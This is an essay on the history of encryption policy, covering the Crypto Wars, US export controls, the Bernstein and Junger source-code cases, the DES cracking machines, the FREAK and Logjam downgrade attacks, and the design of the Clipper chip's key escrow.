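# Encryption Policy and State Power: Key Escrow, Backdoors and What They Suggest for Governing AI Surveillance

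## The question and the technical background

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right secret, called a key, can read it. Until the 1970s, almost all its users were armies, diplomats and spies. Then academic researchers began to publish strong methods, and as computers got cheaper, those methods spread to banks, then to ordinary companies, then to anyone with a phone. Governments, the United States first among them, have tried ever since to limit strong encryption or keep a way to read encrypted data. Researchers, companies and civil liberties groups have fought these efforts in a dispute informally called the Crypto Wars.

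Police have long been able to open a letter or tap a telephone line once a judge agrees, but encryption can make the judge's order useless, even in a murder or child-abuse case. The same encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and journalists' sources from thieves, foreign spies and sometimes the user's own government. The underlying question is whether the spread of such a technology shifts power toward citizens or toward the state.

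### Three answers

*The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992) makes the boldest case that encryption favors citizens over the state. Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, first distributed it at a cryptography conference in 1988 and posted it online four years later. It predicted that people would soon talk and trade over untraceable networks without learning one another's legal names, and that governments would lose much of their ability to tax, regulate and keep secrets, much as the printing press had weakened the medieval guilds. May reasoned that the mathematics already existed and that ten more years of faster computers would make its use "essentially unstoppable". He conceded that many of the state's objections would be valid, and he expected markets in stolen material and even in assassinations. In *Cyphernomicon*, in 1994, he took credit for having foreseen anonymous email and reputation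 systems. He was right about those tools, but governments still collect taxes.

Eric Hughes, who with May gathered the programmers and privacy activists known as the cypherpunks, put the case more carefully in March 1993. *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* defines privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". Hughes argued that governments and companies profit from what they know about people and will not grant privacy out of kindness, so people have to build it themselves, in free software copied too widely for anyone to shut down. Unlike May, Hughes added that privacy extends only as far as other people cooperate, and that it becomes widespread only if a society adopts the tools together.

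Evgeny Morozov, a writer from Belarus, came away much less hopeful after training bloggers across the former Soviet Union. His 2011 book, *The Net Delusion*, attacked the Western belief that the internet undermines dictators. His best evidence is that digital surveillance takes far less labour than the older kind. A KGB officer once said that bugging a single flat took one team to watch the target's workplace, another to watch the spouse's, and a third, of about six people, to drill the wall, place the microphone and repair the wallpaper. With email, the police need no such teams. They can store messages for almost nothing and find the interesting passages by searching for "opposition" or "human rights", and an officer who sees only snippets is less likely to grow fond of the target and tip them off. The marketing manager of a Chinese data-mining firm boasted that the internet police now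 needed one person where they had needed ten.

Citizens also supply much of the material. *The Net Delusion* (Morozov and Myers, 2011), the transcript of a talk about the book, describes how Iranian state news agencies took photographs that protesters had uploaded in 2009, circled the unidentified faces in red and asked the public for names. Morozov argued that censorship could also be tailored to each person. A government that knows what people read and who their friends are can let an investment banker see everything and block only the activist. It can therefore avoid the choice that Western officials assumed a dictator faced, between censoring the internet and hurting the economy or opening it and losing control.

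Slee pointed out in *Internet-Centrism 1 (of 3)* (2011) that the stated aim of Morozov's book is to rescue the internet's promise against authoritarian rule. Its main target is the habit of answering every political question by starting from the internet instead of the local context, so it would be unfair to read Morozov as saying that technology always serves the state. The Internet Governance Project's *What is Evgeny Morozov trying to prove* (2011) said that Morozov's framework could have made the book a classic, but complained that he had not stuck to it.

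Attention to context leads to another answer, that the outcome depends on law, markets and institutions. Lessig, in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, an essay from the time of his 1999 book *Code*, argued that software regulates behaviour as surely as statutes do, and that people choose what the software does. For example, a website that must admit only adults could let visitors prove that they are over 18 and reveal nothing else, or it could also collect their name, address and citizenship. Both designs are technically possible, and which one gets built depends on what customers demand and what the law requires. Because the internet's architecture could change, Lessig thought the most dangerous idea of all was that its nature guaranteed freedom. He argued that if government stood aside, private interests would choose the architecture.

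Lessig and May disagree about what the mathematics settles. *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), an essay by the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway, offers a position between theirs. Encryption can serve the powerful. A film company can stream a scrambled film to a customer whose own device hides the key from them, and key escrow, in which a third party stores a copy of each user's key for release to the state, uses the same mathematics to the government's advantage. But Rogaway thought that ordinary encryption tends to favour ordinary people. It needs no scarce resources, it is easy to share, and people can refuse a system they distrust, although he conceded that this is hard for anyone without technical skill. In his view, those who want encryption to support the powerful have to work at it and may fail. Rosenbloom's *Cryptography and Collective Power* considered grassroots organising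 and found that cryptography had both helped and hindered it. The view that encryption tends to favour ordinary people, but that institutions can overcome this with effort, is a more plausible starting point than either a manifesto's confidence or general gloom about the internet.

### Why encryption is a good test

The case for citizens should be easiest to make with encryption, because a defender can make an attacker's work astronomically harder with almost no extra effort. If technology alone decided who holds power, the argument should have ended once the methods were public. Instead, states tried export bans, then the Clipper chip (a 1993 American design with built-in key escrow), and later a series of legal orders and secret workarounds. This record shows how much institutions can do even when the technology favours citizens. It is weaker evidence about technologies that favour the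 watcher, including AI, which makes it easier to read what surveillance collects.

"Power" is too vague to track across fifty years. Four measures make it more definite:

1. The cost of watching one more person. Tailing a car takes a team of agents, while following a phone takes a request to the phone company.
2. Whether the state must choose targets. The KGB could not bug every flat and had to pick, but a keyword search across everybody's email picks nobody in advance.
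3. Whose consent the citizen's protection depends on. If an email company holds the keys, the company can let the police in without asking the customer.
4. Whether abuse can be detected. A dissident could find a microphone behind the wallpaper, but an official who copies a key leaves nothing behind the wallpaper to find.

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what American agents would spend to follow one suspect for 28 days, the period at issue in a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS tracker. Covert pursuit with five cars came to $275 an hour, or $184,800 in total. A GPS device came to 36 cents an hour, and location data from the cheapest phone company to 4 cents an hour, or $30 in total. Justice Alito had written in the 2012 case that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but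 practical". Bankston and Soltani built on this with a rule of thumb that when a new technique cuts the cost of surveillance tenfold, courts should treat it as breaching a reasonable expectation of privacy, so that law replaces the protection that expense used to give. They admitted that the tenfold line was somewhat arbitrary. The prices are now old, and they leave out equipment and the labour of reviewing the data, which was itself a limit on surveillance for a long time.

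The measures can give conflicting results. Breaking into one suspect's phone is expensive, so the police must choose their targets, but the suspect may never find out.

### Keys, and how long they need to be

A cipher is a procedure that uses a key to turn a readable message into unreadable text. Designers normally publish the procedure so that other experts can look for mistakes, and the secrecy depends entirely on the key, which is a long random number. A key of *n* bits, each a 0 or a 1, has 2<sup>n</sup> possible values, so every added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try.

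Suppose the attacker can test a billion keys a second. For a 40-bit key there are 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possibilities. Dividing by a billion gives 1,100 seconds, which is about 18 minutes. The same sum for longer keys, and for an attacker a thousand times faster, comes out like this:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all, at a billion a second | At a trillion a second |
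|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> | about 18 minutes | about 1 second |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | about 2.3 years | about 20 hours |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | about 10<sup>22</sup> years | about 10<sup>19</sup> years |

On average, a search finds the right key after trying half the possibilities. For a 128-bit key, even half the search would take far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> years. Yet on a modern computer, strong encryption takes roughly as much computing effort as weak encryption. This is why governments cared so much about key length, and why a difference of a few dozen bits could decide whether an intelligence agency could read a message.

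The calculation assumes a random key and a cipher without flaws. A six-digit phone passcode has only a million possibilities, which our attacker would try in a thousandth of a second. Phones compensate by combining the passcode with a secret inside the chip and by limiting the number of guesses, so the protection comes partly from engineering that someone could be ordered to change.

### Sharing a key with a stranger

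Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message. It is fast, but the two parties must first share the key without anyone else copying it, and every pair needs its own. A thousand people who all want to talk privately with one another need 499,500 keys.

Public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman openly proposed in 1976, lets people communicate secretly without first meeting to share a key. Each person has two mathematically linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the matching private key opens it. The link relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant but struggles to recover them from the product. An attacker works on that problem instead of guessing keys one by one, so public keys are usually much longer than 128 bits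 and the table above does not apply to them. Because the method is slow, most systems use it only to agree on a fresh symmetric key, which then encrypts the messages themselves. A key pair can also produce digital signatures. The owner signs a document or a piece of software with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

One weakness is social, because a sender has to know that a public key belongs to the person they want to reach, and whoever hands out the keys could substitute their own. Rogaway gives the example of identity-based encryption, in which a person's email address serves as their public key. This is convenient because the sender has nothing to look up. But a central authority must issue every private key, so it can read everybody's messages, and a government has one obvious place to send demands for access.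 Papers on the scheme usually call that authority a "private key generator", which sounds more like an algorithm than an institution with power over its users.

### Where the data is, and who can open it

Data in transit is moving across a network, while stored data sits on a phone, a laptop or a company's server. A service can encrypt one without encrypting the other. When a browser connects securely to a webmail site, encryption hides the message from anyone tapping the line, but the company's server decrypts it on arrival, so the company can read it, search it or give it to the police. The company may then encrypt its disks, which protects the messages if someone steals the disks, but a court can still order the company to hand the messages over because it has the key.

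With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company carrying the message cannot read it. This is a large change on the consent measure, because the police can no longer get the message by getting the company to agree.

Most of the political fight is over proposals to reverse that change. Exceptional access means any designed way for the state to read encrypted data under legal authority, and key escrow is one form of it. Critics call any such access a backdoor. Supporters dislike the word because it implies secret entry, which doesn't describe a published system that requires a judge's order. The word fits best where the access is hidden from users or imposed on them.

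### What strong encryption leaves exposed

An encrypted message is still readable when the sender types it and when the recipient reads it. Morozov lists a few ways to exploit this: software that records each keystroke, a tiny camera behind the chair, or a microphone pointed from the flat next door. In 2009, campaigners against a bauxite mine in Vietnam lost control of their computers after an intruder replaced a popular Vietnamese typing program on a trusted website with an infected copy. Morozov thought the government was probably responsible. Longer encryption keys would not have helped, because the intruder already had access to the campaigners' computers.

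Metadata is information about a communication other than its content, such as who contacted whom, when, from where and for how long. A network needs some of it to deliver a message. It can also be as revealing as the content, as with an hour-long call to a suicide helpline at two in the morning. In 1981 the cryptographer David Chaum proposed a defence called the mix network. The sender wraps a message in several layers of encryption, one for each relay on its route. Each relay removes a layer, waits until it has a batch of messages and sends them on in a different order, so that an observer cannot match incoming messages with outgoing ones. Rogaway argued that academic cryptographers then neglected the problem. He compared the ten most cited papers that built on Chaum's with the ten most cited that built on a famous theoretical paper of about the same date, and found that the two groups had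 no publication venue in common. Twenty papers is a small sample, but the result fits his complaint that the field moved away from its most political question.

Backups quietly undo much of the protection that end-to-end encryption provides. A phone may copy its owner's messages to a company's server every night, and if the company holds the key to that copy, it can read them. A user who turns the feature off can still be exposed by a friend who left it on.

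The recipient of a message can always expose it by forwarding it, photographing the screen or testifying in court, and may turn out to be an informer. In a group of two hundred, one such person is enough. Hughes recognized in 1993 that both parties to any dealing remember it, and he would not have wanted a law to stop them from speaking about it. He advised telling the other party only what the dealing requires.

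## Export controls on encryption, 1976 to 2000

In the early 1970s, Americans outside government could find very little to read about serious encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, employed most of the experts and classified their work. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) dates the end of this near monopoly to 1976, when Diffie and Hellman published their paper on public-key encryption. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT turned the idea into a working system, RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

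Diffie had arrived at the idea partly by thinking about the NSA's position. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalled a dinner in 1974 at which a colleague mentioned that an IBM cipher was about to become a national standard. He reasoned that the NSA would not want a strong standard, because it might then be unable to read messages, but would be disgraced if it endorsed a weak one and anyone found out. When the government published the proposed Data Encryption Standard (DES) in March 1975, he thought he saw how the agency had solved this problem. The design might well be sound, but the key was only 56 bits long. The NSA had pressed IBM for a 48-bit key, and they had compromised on 56.

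Diffie first estimated that a $650 million machine could find a DES key in a week. He and Hellman then lowered the estimate to $20 million and one day. Trying every 56-bit key in a day means testing about 830 billion keys a second, which a large government could do in 1977 but a company could not. The NBS, the federal standards bureau responsible for DES, held a workshop on how to design such a machine, but the government still approved the 56-bit key.

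### The NSA and the academics

In a once-secret internal history, the NSA admitted that it had "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public". It first sought influence over research grants. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, already let the NSA comment on the technical merits of grant proposals. In 1977 two NSA officials went to see John Pasta, who ran the foundation's mathematics and computing division, about a larger role. Pasta thought academic freedom was at stake and refused to give the agency any control over grants. The NSA had already missed RSA when it reviewed Rivest's grant application. Government cryptographers had secretly discovered the same method five years earlier, but the application was worded so generally that nobody noticed the threat, and the agency sent it back without comment.

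In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium on cryptography. He argued that, under arms-export rules, many of the papers needed government approval before publication. Meyer did not mention his employer, but a journalist at *Science* soon identified it. Researchers hurried to get legal advice, and some wondered whether the government might arrest them.

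The letter went out almost the same day Admiral Bobby Inman became the NSA's director. Some of Inman's staff wanted to do nothing, because a public argument about cryptography might prompt other countries, especially in the Third World, to buy better equipment. Inman first tried legislation, and his lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could hold back sensitive research for up to five years, with prison terms of up to five years for anyone who defied it. Congress never seriously considered the bill, and President Carter was meanwhile moving responsibility for civilian cryptography toward the Commerce Department.

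So Inman negotiated with academics. At Berkeley he spent an hour in what he called "a dialogue of the deaf", until the vice chancellor asked the faculty what they would do if Inman was telling the truth about national security. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by any NSA director. He said his agency would not still be in the business if it did not sometimes break codes, and that uncontrolled publication put its ability to do so at risk. Meetings under the American Council on Education then produced a voluntary system in which researchers could submit papers to a five-member board, where the NSA held a minority of seats. Hellman voted for the system, but George Davida, another academic cryptographer, opposed any controls.

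According to the NSA, the board asked for very few changes, and the agency even helped Shamir get a secrecy order lifted from a patent application. This account can't include the topics that people quietly avoided. The NSA also began to fund cryptographic research, and Hellman was among the first to apply. Researchers still had the final say over what they published, but the government had stronger powers over exports.

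### How the export rules worked

The Arms Export Control Act let the president draw up a list of military goods that nobody could export without a licence from the State Department. This munitions list covered tanks, body armour and radar, as well as software that could keep information secret. An exporter who was unsure whether a product was on the list could ask the department, but the statute barred courts from reviewing the answer.

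The rules applied to encryption tools, not to encrypted messages, which people could still send abroad. "Export" was defined broadly. It included putting a program on a website that foreigners could reach and, under the later rules, giving it to a foreign national inside the United States. By the early 1990s a company could usually get permission to export a mass-market product if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, the weakest length in the earlier table. The State Department refused most applications for longer keys, though it was more lenient with banks and other special users.

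Export-grade encryption also reached users inside the United States. A company could write one program for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else, but it then had to build, test and support both. Jarvis and Martin found in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that manufacturers often made only the weaker version, which was legal everywhere. Netscape did make two versions of its browser, an American one with 128-bit keys and an international one with 40-bit keys, but the American version was so much trouble to get that most users, even in the United States, ended up with the international one. The export rules thus limited the use of strong encryption in the United States, although Congress had passed no law against it there.

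Licensing also gave officials an early look at what companies were building. Kehl and colleagues point out that the government could approve one algorithm quickly and delay another, steering the industry without publishing a reason. Some companies told the National Research Council, which advises Congress on science, that they avoided criticising the system publicly because they depended on its officials.

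### PGP

In January 1991 Senator Joe Biden added a clause to an anti-terrorism bill stating Congress's view that communications companies should make sure the government could obtain the readable contents of messages when the law allowed. The clause would not have been binding and never became law, but it alarmed Philip Zimmermann, a programmer who had been working on an encryption tool for ordinary people. He hurried to finish the tool and released it free that year, before Congress could make such tools illegal.

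Zimmermann called his program Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. It used public keys to give anyone with a personal computer end-to-end encryption for email and files. Zimmermann said he shared the code only with other Americans, and distributing it inside the United States was legal. PGP soon spread around the world.

US Customs opened a formal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993. Exporting the program without a licence was a federal crime, and the question was whether putting it on an American site, where foreigners could copy it, counted as export. Jarvis and Martin note that the case began two months before the White House announced the Clipper chip, and they suspect a connection but have no direct evidence of one. In early 1996 the US attorney's office in California announced, without giving a reason, that it would not prosecute. By then Zimmermann had been under criminal investigation for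 three years, and anyone else who wanted to give encryption away had reason to fear the same.

PGP mattered less to the intelligence agencies than its fame suggests, because it was too hard for the average person to use. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, later told Jarvis and Martin that PGP was "background noise" in policy circles. The administration was much more worried about what Microsoft might ship.

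### Is source code speech?

In the 1990s, three men challenged the export rules in court. Each wanted to publish source code, the text of a program as a programmer writes it. If source code is speech, requiring a licence before publication is a prior restraint, the kind of censorship that American courts tolerate least.

The State Department treated the same source code differently in print and on disk. In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with many pages of source code at the back. The department said he could. A week after that answer, he asked about a floppy disk containing the same source code, and the department classified it as a munition. By then the book had sold about 15,000 copies, more than 1,500 of them overseas.

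Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed for the sake of argument that the code was protected speech. But he found that the government was regulating the disk because of what it could do, regardless of any ideas it expressed. He therefore applied a less strict test, under which the rule had to serve an important interest without restricting more speech than necessary. Karn argued that the same algorithms were already available abroad. Richey answered that this was a disagreement with the president's foreign policy, which courts should not settle. He also noted that Karn had conceded a practical difference between the book and the disk, since typing or scanning code from a book takes longer than copying a disk.

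Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a program called Snuffle partly to make the export rules look silly. The government restricted the export of ciphers but not of one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output from which nobody can recover the input. Snuffle, less than four printed pages long, turned any such function into a cipher. The code he wanted to publish left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. The State Department still ruled that he needed a licence for the code, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper. It reversed its ruling on the paper only after he sued in 1995. McCullagh (2003) reported that he had by then spent three years arguing with officials.

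In two rulings in 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code was speech and that the arms rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on it. President Clinton then moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Patel struck down the new Commerce rules in 1997, but her order did not take effect while the government appealed.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed with Patel by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that such code does not lose its protection as speech just because a computer can also use it. The court rejected the licensing system because officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy,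 with no more specific standard. They had 90 days to decide, but a case referred to the president had no deadline, and no court could review the result. Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive. She added that the case concerned more people than a few scientists, because encryption might help everyone recover some of the privacy they had lost in the electronic age.

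The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought that encryption source code was mostly a tool. He accepted that professors discuss it, but said the great majority of people who want it only want to keep their messages secret. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but would not have struck them down entirely. How to treat code that is both text and tool seems to me the hard question in all three cases, because a few keystrokes turn the text into a working program, and any rule about one inevitably affects the other.

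Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for the course. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were subject to export controls. He could export the printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it included controlled software. A district judge held in 1998 that the code was too functional to count as protected speech. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It reasoned that programmers communicate with one another in source code, as musicians do in scores, even though most people can read neither. The court also said that national security could outweigh this protection in some cases, but that the government would have to show that the harm was real.

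Neither appeal produced a final ruling on the licences. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government changed the rules in January 2000 and largely exempted publicly available source code. Because of this change, Bernstein's case went back to Judge Patel and Junger's went back to his district court. In 2002 a government lawyer assured Patel that officials did not want researchers to email them about every change to an algorithm, and she dismissed the case because nobody was threatening Bernstein any longer. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), Bernstein said he would return to court if the government started harassing researchers.

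The Sixth Circuit's holding that source code is protected speech still stands, but no appeals court ruling in force settles whether the government may require a licence to publish it. The researchers got the freedom they wanted mainly because the executive branch relaxed its regulations, which it could in principle tighten again.

### The DES cracker and the end of the controls

While the lawyers argued, the cost of breaking DES kept falling. In 1981 Robert Jueneman, who worked for a satellite company, predicted that $500,000 would soon be enough to find a key every hour. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) described a $1 million machine in detail, using only mature technology to avoid speculating about the future. Nobody had yet publicly built such a machine when volunteers with ordinary computers won a prize contest in 1997 by finding a DES key in five months. Another group won a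 second contest in early 1998, in 39 days.

Diffie thought these contests proved less than they seemed to. An eavesdropper needs a private machine that works day after day, and cannot ask thousands of strangers for help. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that was also backing Bernstein's lawsuit, unveiled such a machine, which it had built from custom chips. The machine cost about $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. The EFF published the plans as a book. The following January, the same machine and about 100,000 networked computers together found a key in 22 hours.

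| Year | Machine | Cost | Time to find a DES key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Diffie's first estimate | $650 million | a week |
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman's design | $20 million | a day |
| 1981 | Jueneman's forecast for 1985 | $500,000 | an hour |
| 1994 | Wiener's design | $1 million | 3.5 hours on average |
| 1998 | EFF's machine, actually built | $250,000 | 56 hours |

Trying every DES key would have taken the EFF's machine about nine days. There are 65,536 times as many DES keys as 40-bit keys, so the same machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Key length therefore affects whether the state must choose its targets. An agency with one such machine would have to choose carefully which DES messages to spend several days on, but it could read thousands of messages a day if they used export-grade encryption.

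The government relaxed export controls in stages. When it moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department in late 1996, it also offered companies export licences for 56-bit products if they promised to build in key recovery, a later version of key escrow. It dropped that condition in September 1998, two months after the EFF had broken a 56-bit key. A year later it announced that companies could export retail products with keys of any length, and the January 2000 rules allowed this after a one-time review of each product. Some paperwork and the bans on sales to a few embargoed countries remained.

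### What the delay was worth

Export controls could be useful to the government without keeping strong encryption from everybody. They therefore had a rationale even though, by 1999, researchers at George Washington University could count more than 500 foreign companies making or selling encryption products in nearly 70 countries. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, told the court in Karn's case that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to hide information vital to national security. Even if some strong products existed, fewer targets would use them while most commercial software had weak encryption. Judge Richey agreed that without the controls, foreign targets would have more such products to choose from.

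Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer in the early 1990s, told Jarvis and Martin decades later that the agency knew criminals, terrorists and Zimmermann could write their own encryption. It would gladly have accepted that if it could be sure that no company making more than $10 million a year would ever try, because it expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. By that standard, the controls worked fairly well. For most of the 1990s, popular products sold abroad had encryption that the NSA could break, and the well-known alternative was too awkward for most people. Kehl and colleagues, who oppose the controls, agree that one purpose of the controls was delay. That delay gave the NSA several more years of readable foreign messages, which were valuable and may have included warnings of attacks that the public never heard about.

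The costs are easier to see but not much easier to measure. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, projected in 1998 that American companies would lose between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. It made that projection in the middle of a lobbying fight, and the wide range suggests a rough estimate. A panel advising the president found in the same year that business customers refused to buy some software without proper encryption, and that American companies were sending them to foreign suppliers for it. The National Research Council had recommended in 1996 that the government gradually relax the controls without abolishing them, which seems about right given the evidence at the time.

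I think the delay was real and that the government's defenders deserve credit for saying so plainly. Outsiders can't judge what the intelligence was worth, because the successes are secret. But the NSA was never the only party that could break a 40-bit key, so everyone who used the weak version was also exposed to thieves and foreign spies. Some of that exposure lasted long after the rules had ended.

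### FREAK and Logjam

When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the website's server a list of the encryption methods it accepts, and the server picks one. In the 1990s, American servers had to include export-grade methods to connect with foreign browsers. After 2000 nobody needed these methods, but many servers still offered them because removing an old option takes effort and leaving it seemed harmless.

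In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, short for "Factoring RSA Export Keys". It needs an attacker who can alter traffic between the browser and the server, for example on a café's wireless network, and it works like this:

1. The browser asks for ordinary strong RSA encryption. The attacker changes the request so that it asks for the export-grade version.
2. The server, which still supports that version, sends back a temporary 512-bit RSA key, the longest that the old rules allowed, and signs it with its real key.
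3. The browser never asked for a weak key and should refuse it. Because of a bug in several widely used programs, including Apple's, many browsers accepted it.
4. The browser uses the weak key to send the secret from which both sides will make their encryption keys. The attacker factors the 512-bit number, recovers the secret and can then read or change everything. They can also forge the messages by which the two sides check that nobody has tampered with the opening exchange.

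Factoring the key is the slowest part of breaking 512-bit RSA encryption. According to Richard Clayton, a Cambridge computer scientist, the first public factoring of a 512-bit RSA number, around the time the controls ended, used 292 machines and a Cray supercomputer, and the factoring alone took more than five months. By 2015 anyone could rent enough computing power to do it in about seven hours for roughly $100. Many servers also kept the same temporary key until someone restarted them, so factoring one key could expose every vulnerable connection to a server for days or weeks. When the researchers went public, about 37 percent of servers with certificates that browsers trusted would still provide an export-grade key.

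Logjam followed in May. It attacked the other common method of agreeing on a key, which comes directly from Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper, and it did not depend on a browser bug. The server signs the numbers it sends, but in the protocol versions then in use the signature did not cover the choice of method. An attacker could therefore request the export-grade version and pass the server's weak 512-bit numbers on to a browser that could not tell why they were so short. About 8 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Most of the computation needed to break such an exchange depends only on one large prime number, and 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same prime. After a week of computation on that prime, the researchers could break each new connection in about a minute.

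There is no public record of criminals using either attack on a large scale, and both required the attacker to be on the victim's network. The NSA's own website was among those still vulnerable to FREAK when the attack became public. Engineers who left an obsolete option enabled for fifteen years share the blame with the officials who had required it. Browser makers fixed the problem within weeks by refusing the short keys.

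## The Clipper chip and the failure of key escrow, 1993 to 1998

Export controls limited what American companies could sell abroad, but no law stopped them from selling strong encryption at home. In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600D, a box that plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base. If both people on a call had one, they could push a button and the boxes would digitize their voices and encrypt them with DES. Blaze (2011), then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wrote in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government worried criminals would use the boxes to defeat wiretaps. By his account, the NSA hurriedly designed an encryption system that the police could get into, and AT&T agreed to use it in place of DES. In return, the government promised to buy a large number of the new boxes, which cost more than $1,000 each, and AT&T recalled the old ones.

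The FBI worried more broadly that unregulated encryption would "establish an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities", as it wrote in a classified 1992 report quoted by Jarvis and Martin. It wanted encryption that a user's enemies could not break but the police could decrypt during a call, and it wanted to ban all other encryption. The Clinton White House preferred a milder policy. Stewart Baker of the NSA recalled Vice President Al Gore saying that key escrow "elegantly addresses the issue", while every other option required unsatisfying compromises.

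Gore had a point, because very few people encrypted their telephone calls in 1993. Anyone who bought the new box would gain protection from thieves, business rivals and foreign spies, and would be no more exposed to the police than before. The police would keep a power that judges already supervised. Denning and Smid wrote in *Key Escrowing Today* that court-ordered wiretaps had been essential against organised crime, drug trafficking and public corruption.

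The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (16 April 1993) presented the plan as a "voluntary program". It had to be voluntary because Congress had given the president no power to control private encryption. Froomkin's *It Came From Planet Clipper* (1996) explained how the administration tried to use the government's buying power instead. Federal agencies would buy many devices containing the new Clipper chip, lowering the price. People who wanted secure calls with the government would need the same chip, and others would follow. Manufacturers could also export Clipper devices to most customers, but not other strong encryption.

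The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the NBS, made the design a federal standard in February 1994. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) records comments from 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, nearly all of them opposed. The EFF collected and forwarded 225 of these, so they were not a representative sample of public opinion. Some critics doubted that criminals would use encryption that the government had announced it could read. NIST replied that the administration wanted escrowed devices to become widespread. This partly answered the objection, because if nearly every secure telephone contained the chip, a criminal who bought one off the shelf would have it too. NIST expected the escrow system to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

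### Inside the chip

Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown computer scientist who advised the FBI, was one of five outside experts who reviewed the chip. Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST. Both knew the design well, but they said their article did not assess how effective the safeguards would be.

The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a symmetric cipher designed by the NSA. Its 80-bit key was 24 bits longer than a DES key, so it had about 16.8 million times as many possible values. Trying them all at a trillion a second would take about 38,000 years. The NSA kept the cipher secret so that no one could write software that used it without the escrow. The secrecy also kept most cryptographers from examining it. The outside experts reported no significant risk of a hidden weakness, but the public could not check this until the NSA published Skipjack in 1998.

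Each chip contained a 32-bit identifier, its own 80-bit unit key, and a family key that was the same in every chip. When technicians programmed a batch of chips, their computer split each unit key into two components, and one went to each of two escrow agents in the executive branch, NIST and a division of the Treasury Department.

The computer split the unit key into two components of 80 bits each, one for each agent. Comparing the components bit by bit gave the key, with a 0 where they matched and a 1 where they differed. With four bits, for example, the components 0110 and 1101 give the key 1011. Someone who has only 0110 learns nothing about the key, because all sixteen four-bit keys remain possible. If the computer had cut the key in half instead, each agent would have had only 40 bits left to guess.

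At the start of a call, the two boxes agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key by Diffie and Hellman's method. Each chip then sent the other a 128-bit law enforcement access field with three parts:

| Part | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Lets the police decrypt the call |
| Chip identifier | 32 bits | Shows the police which unit key to request |
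| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip detect a false field |

The sending chip encrypted the whole field again with the family key, so that an ordinary eavesdropper could not read even the identifier. The receiving chip already had the session key and did not need the field to decrypt the call, but it would not decrypt anything until it had received a field with a correct checksum. This requirement was meant to stop people from using Skipjack while shutting out the police.

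### From court order to conversation

Suppose a judge allows the FBI to tap a suspected drug dealer's telephone, and the calls turn out to be encrypted with Clipper. The investigation would go like this:

1. An agent passes the intercepted call through a special decryption machine that contains the family key. The machine opens the access field and reads the chip's identifier.
2. The agent sends the identifier to both escrow agents, with a certificate of the legal authority for the wiretap. A government lawyer involved in the case must confirm that the wiretap is authorised.
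3. Officers from each escrow agent find the component for that chip and bring it to the FBI on a disk. The machine combines the two components into the unit key, without anyone seeing it.
4. The machine uses the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt both sides of the conversation.
5. When the authorised period ends, the FBI agent erases the unit key, and each escrow agent receives confirmation.

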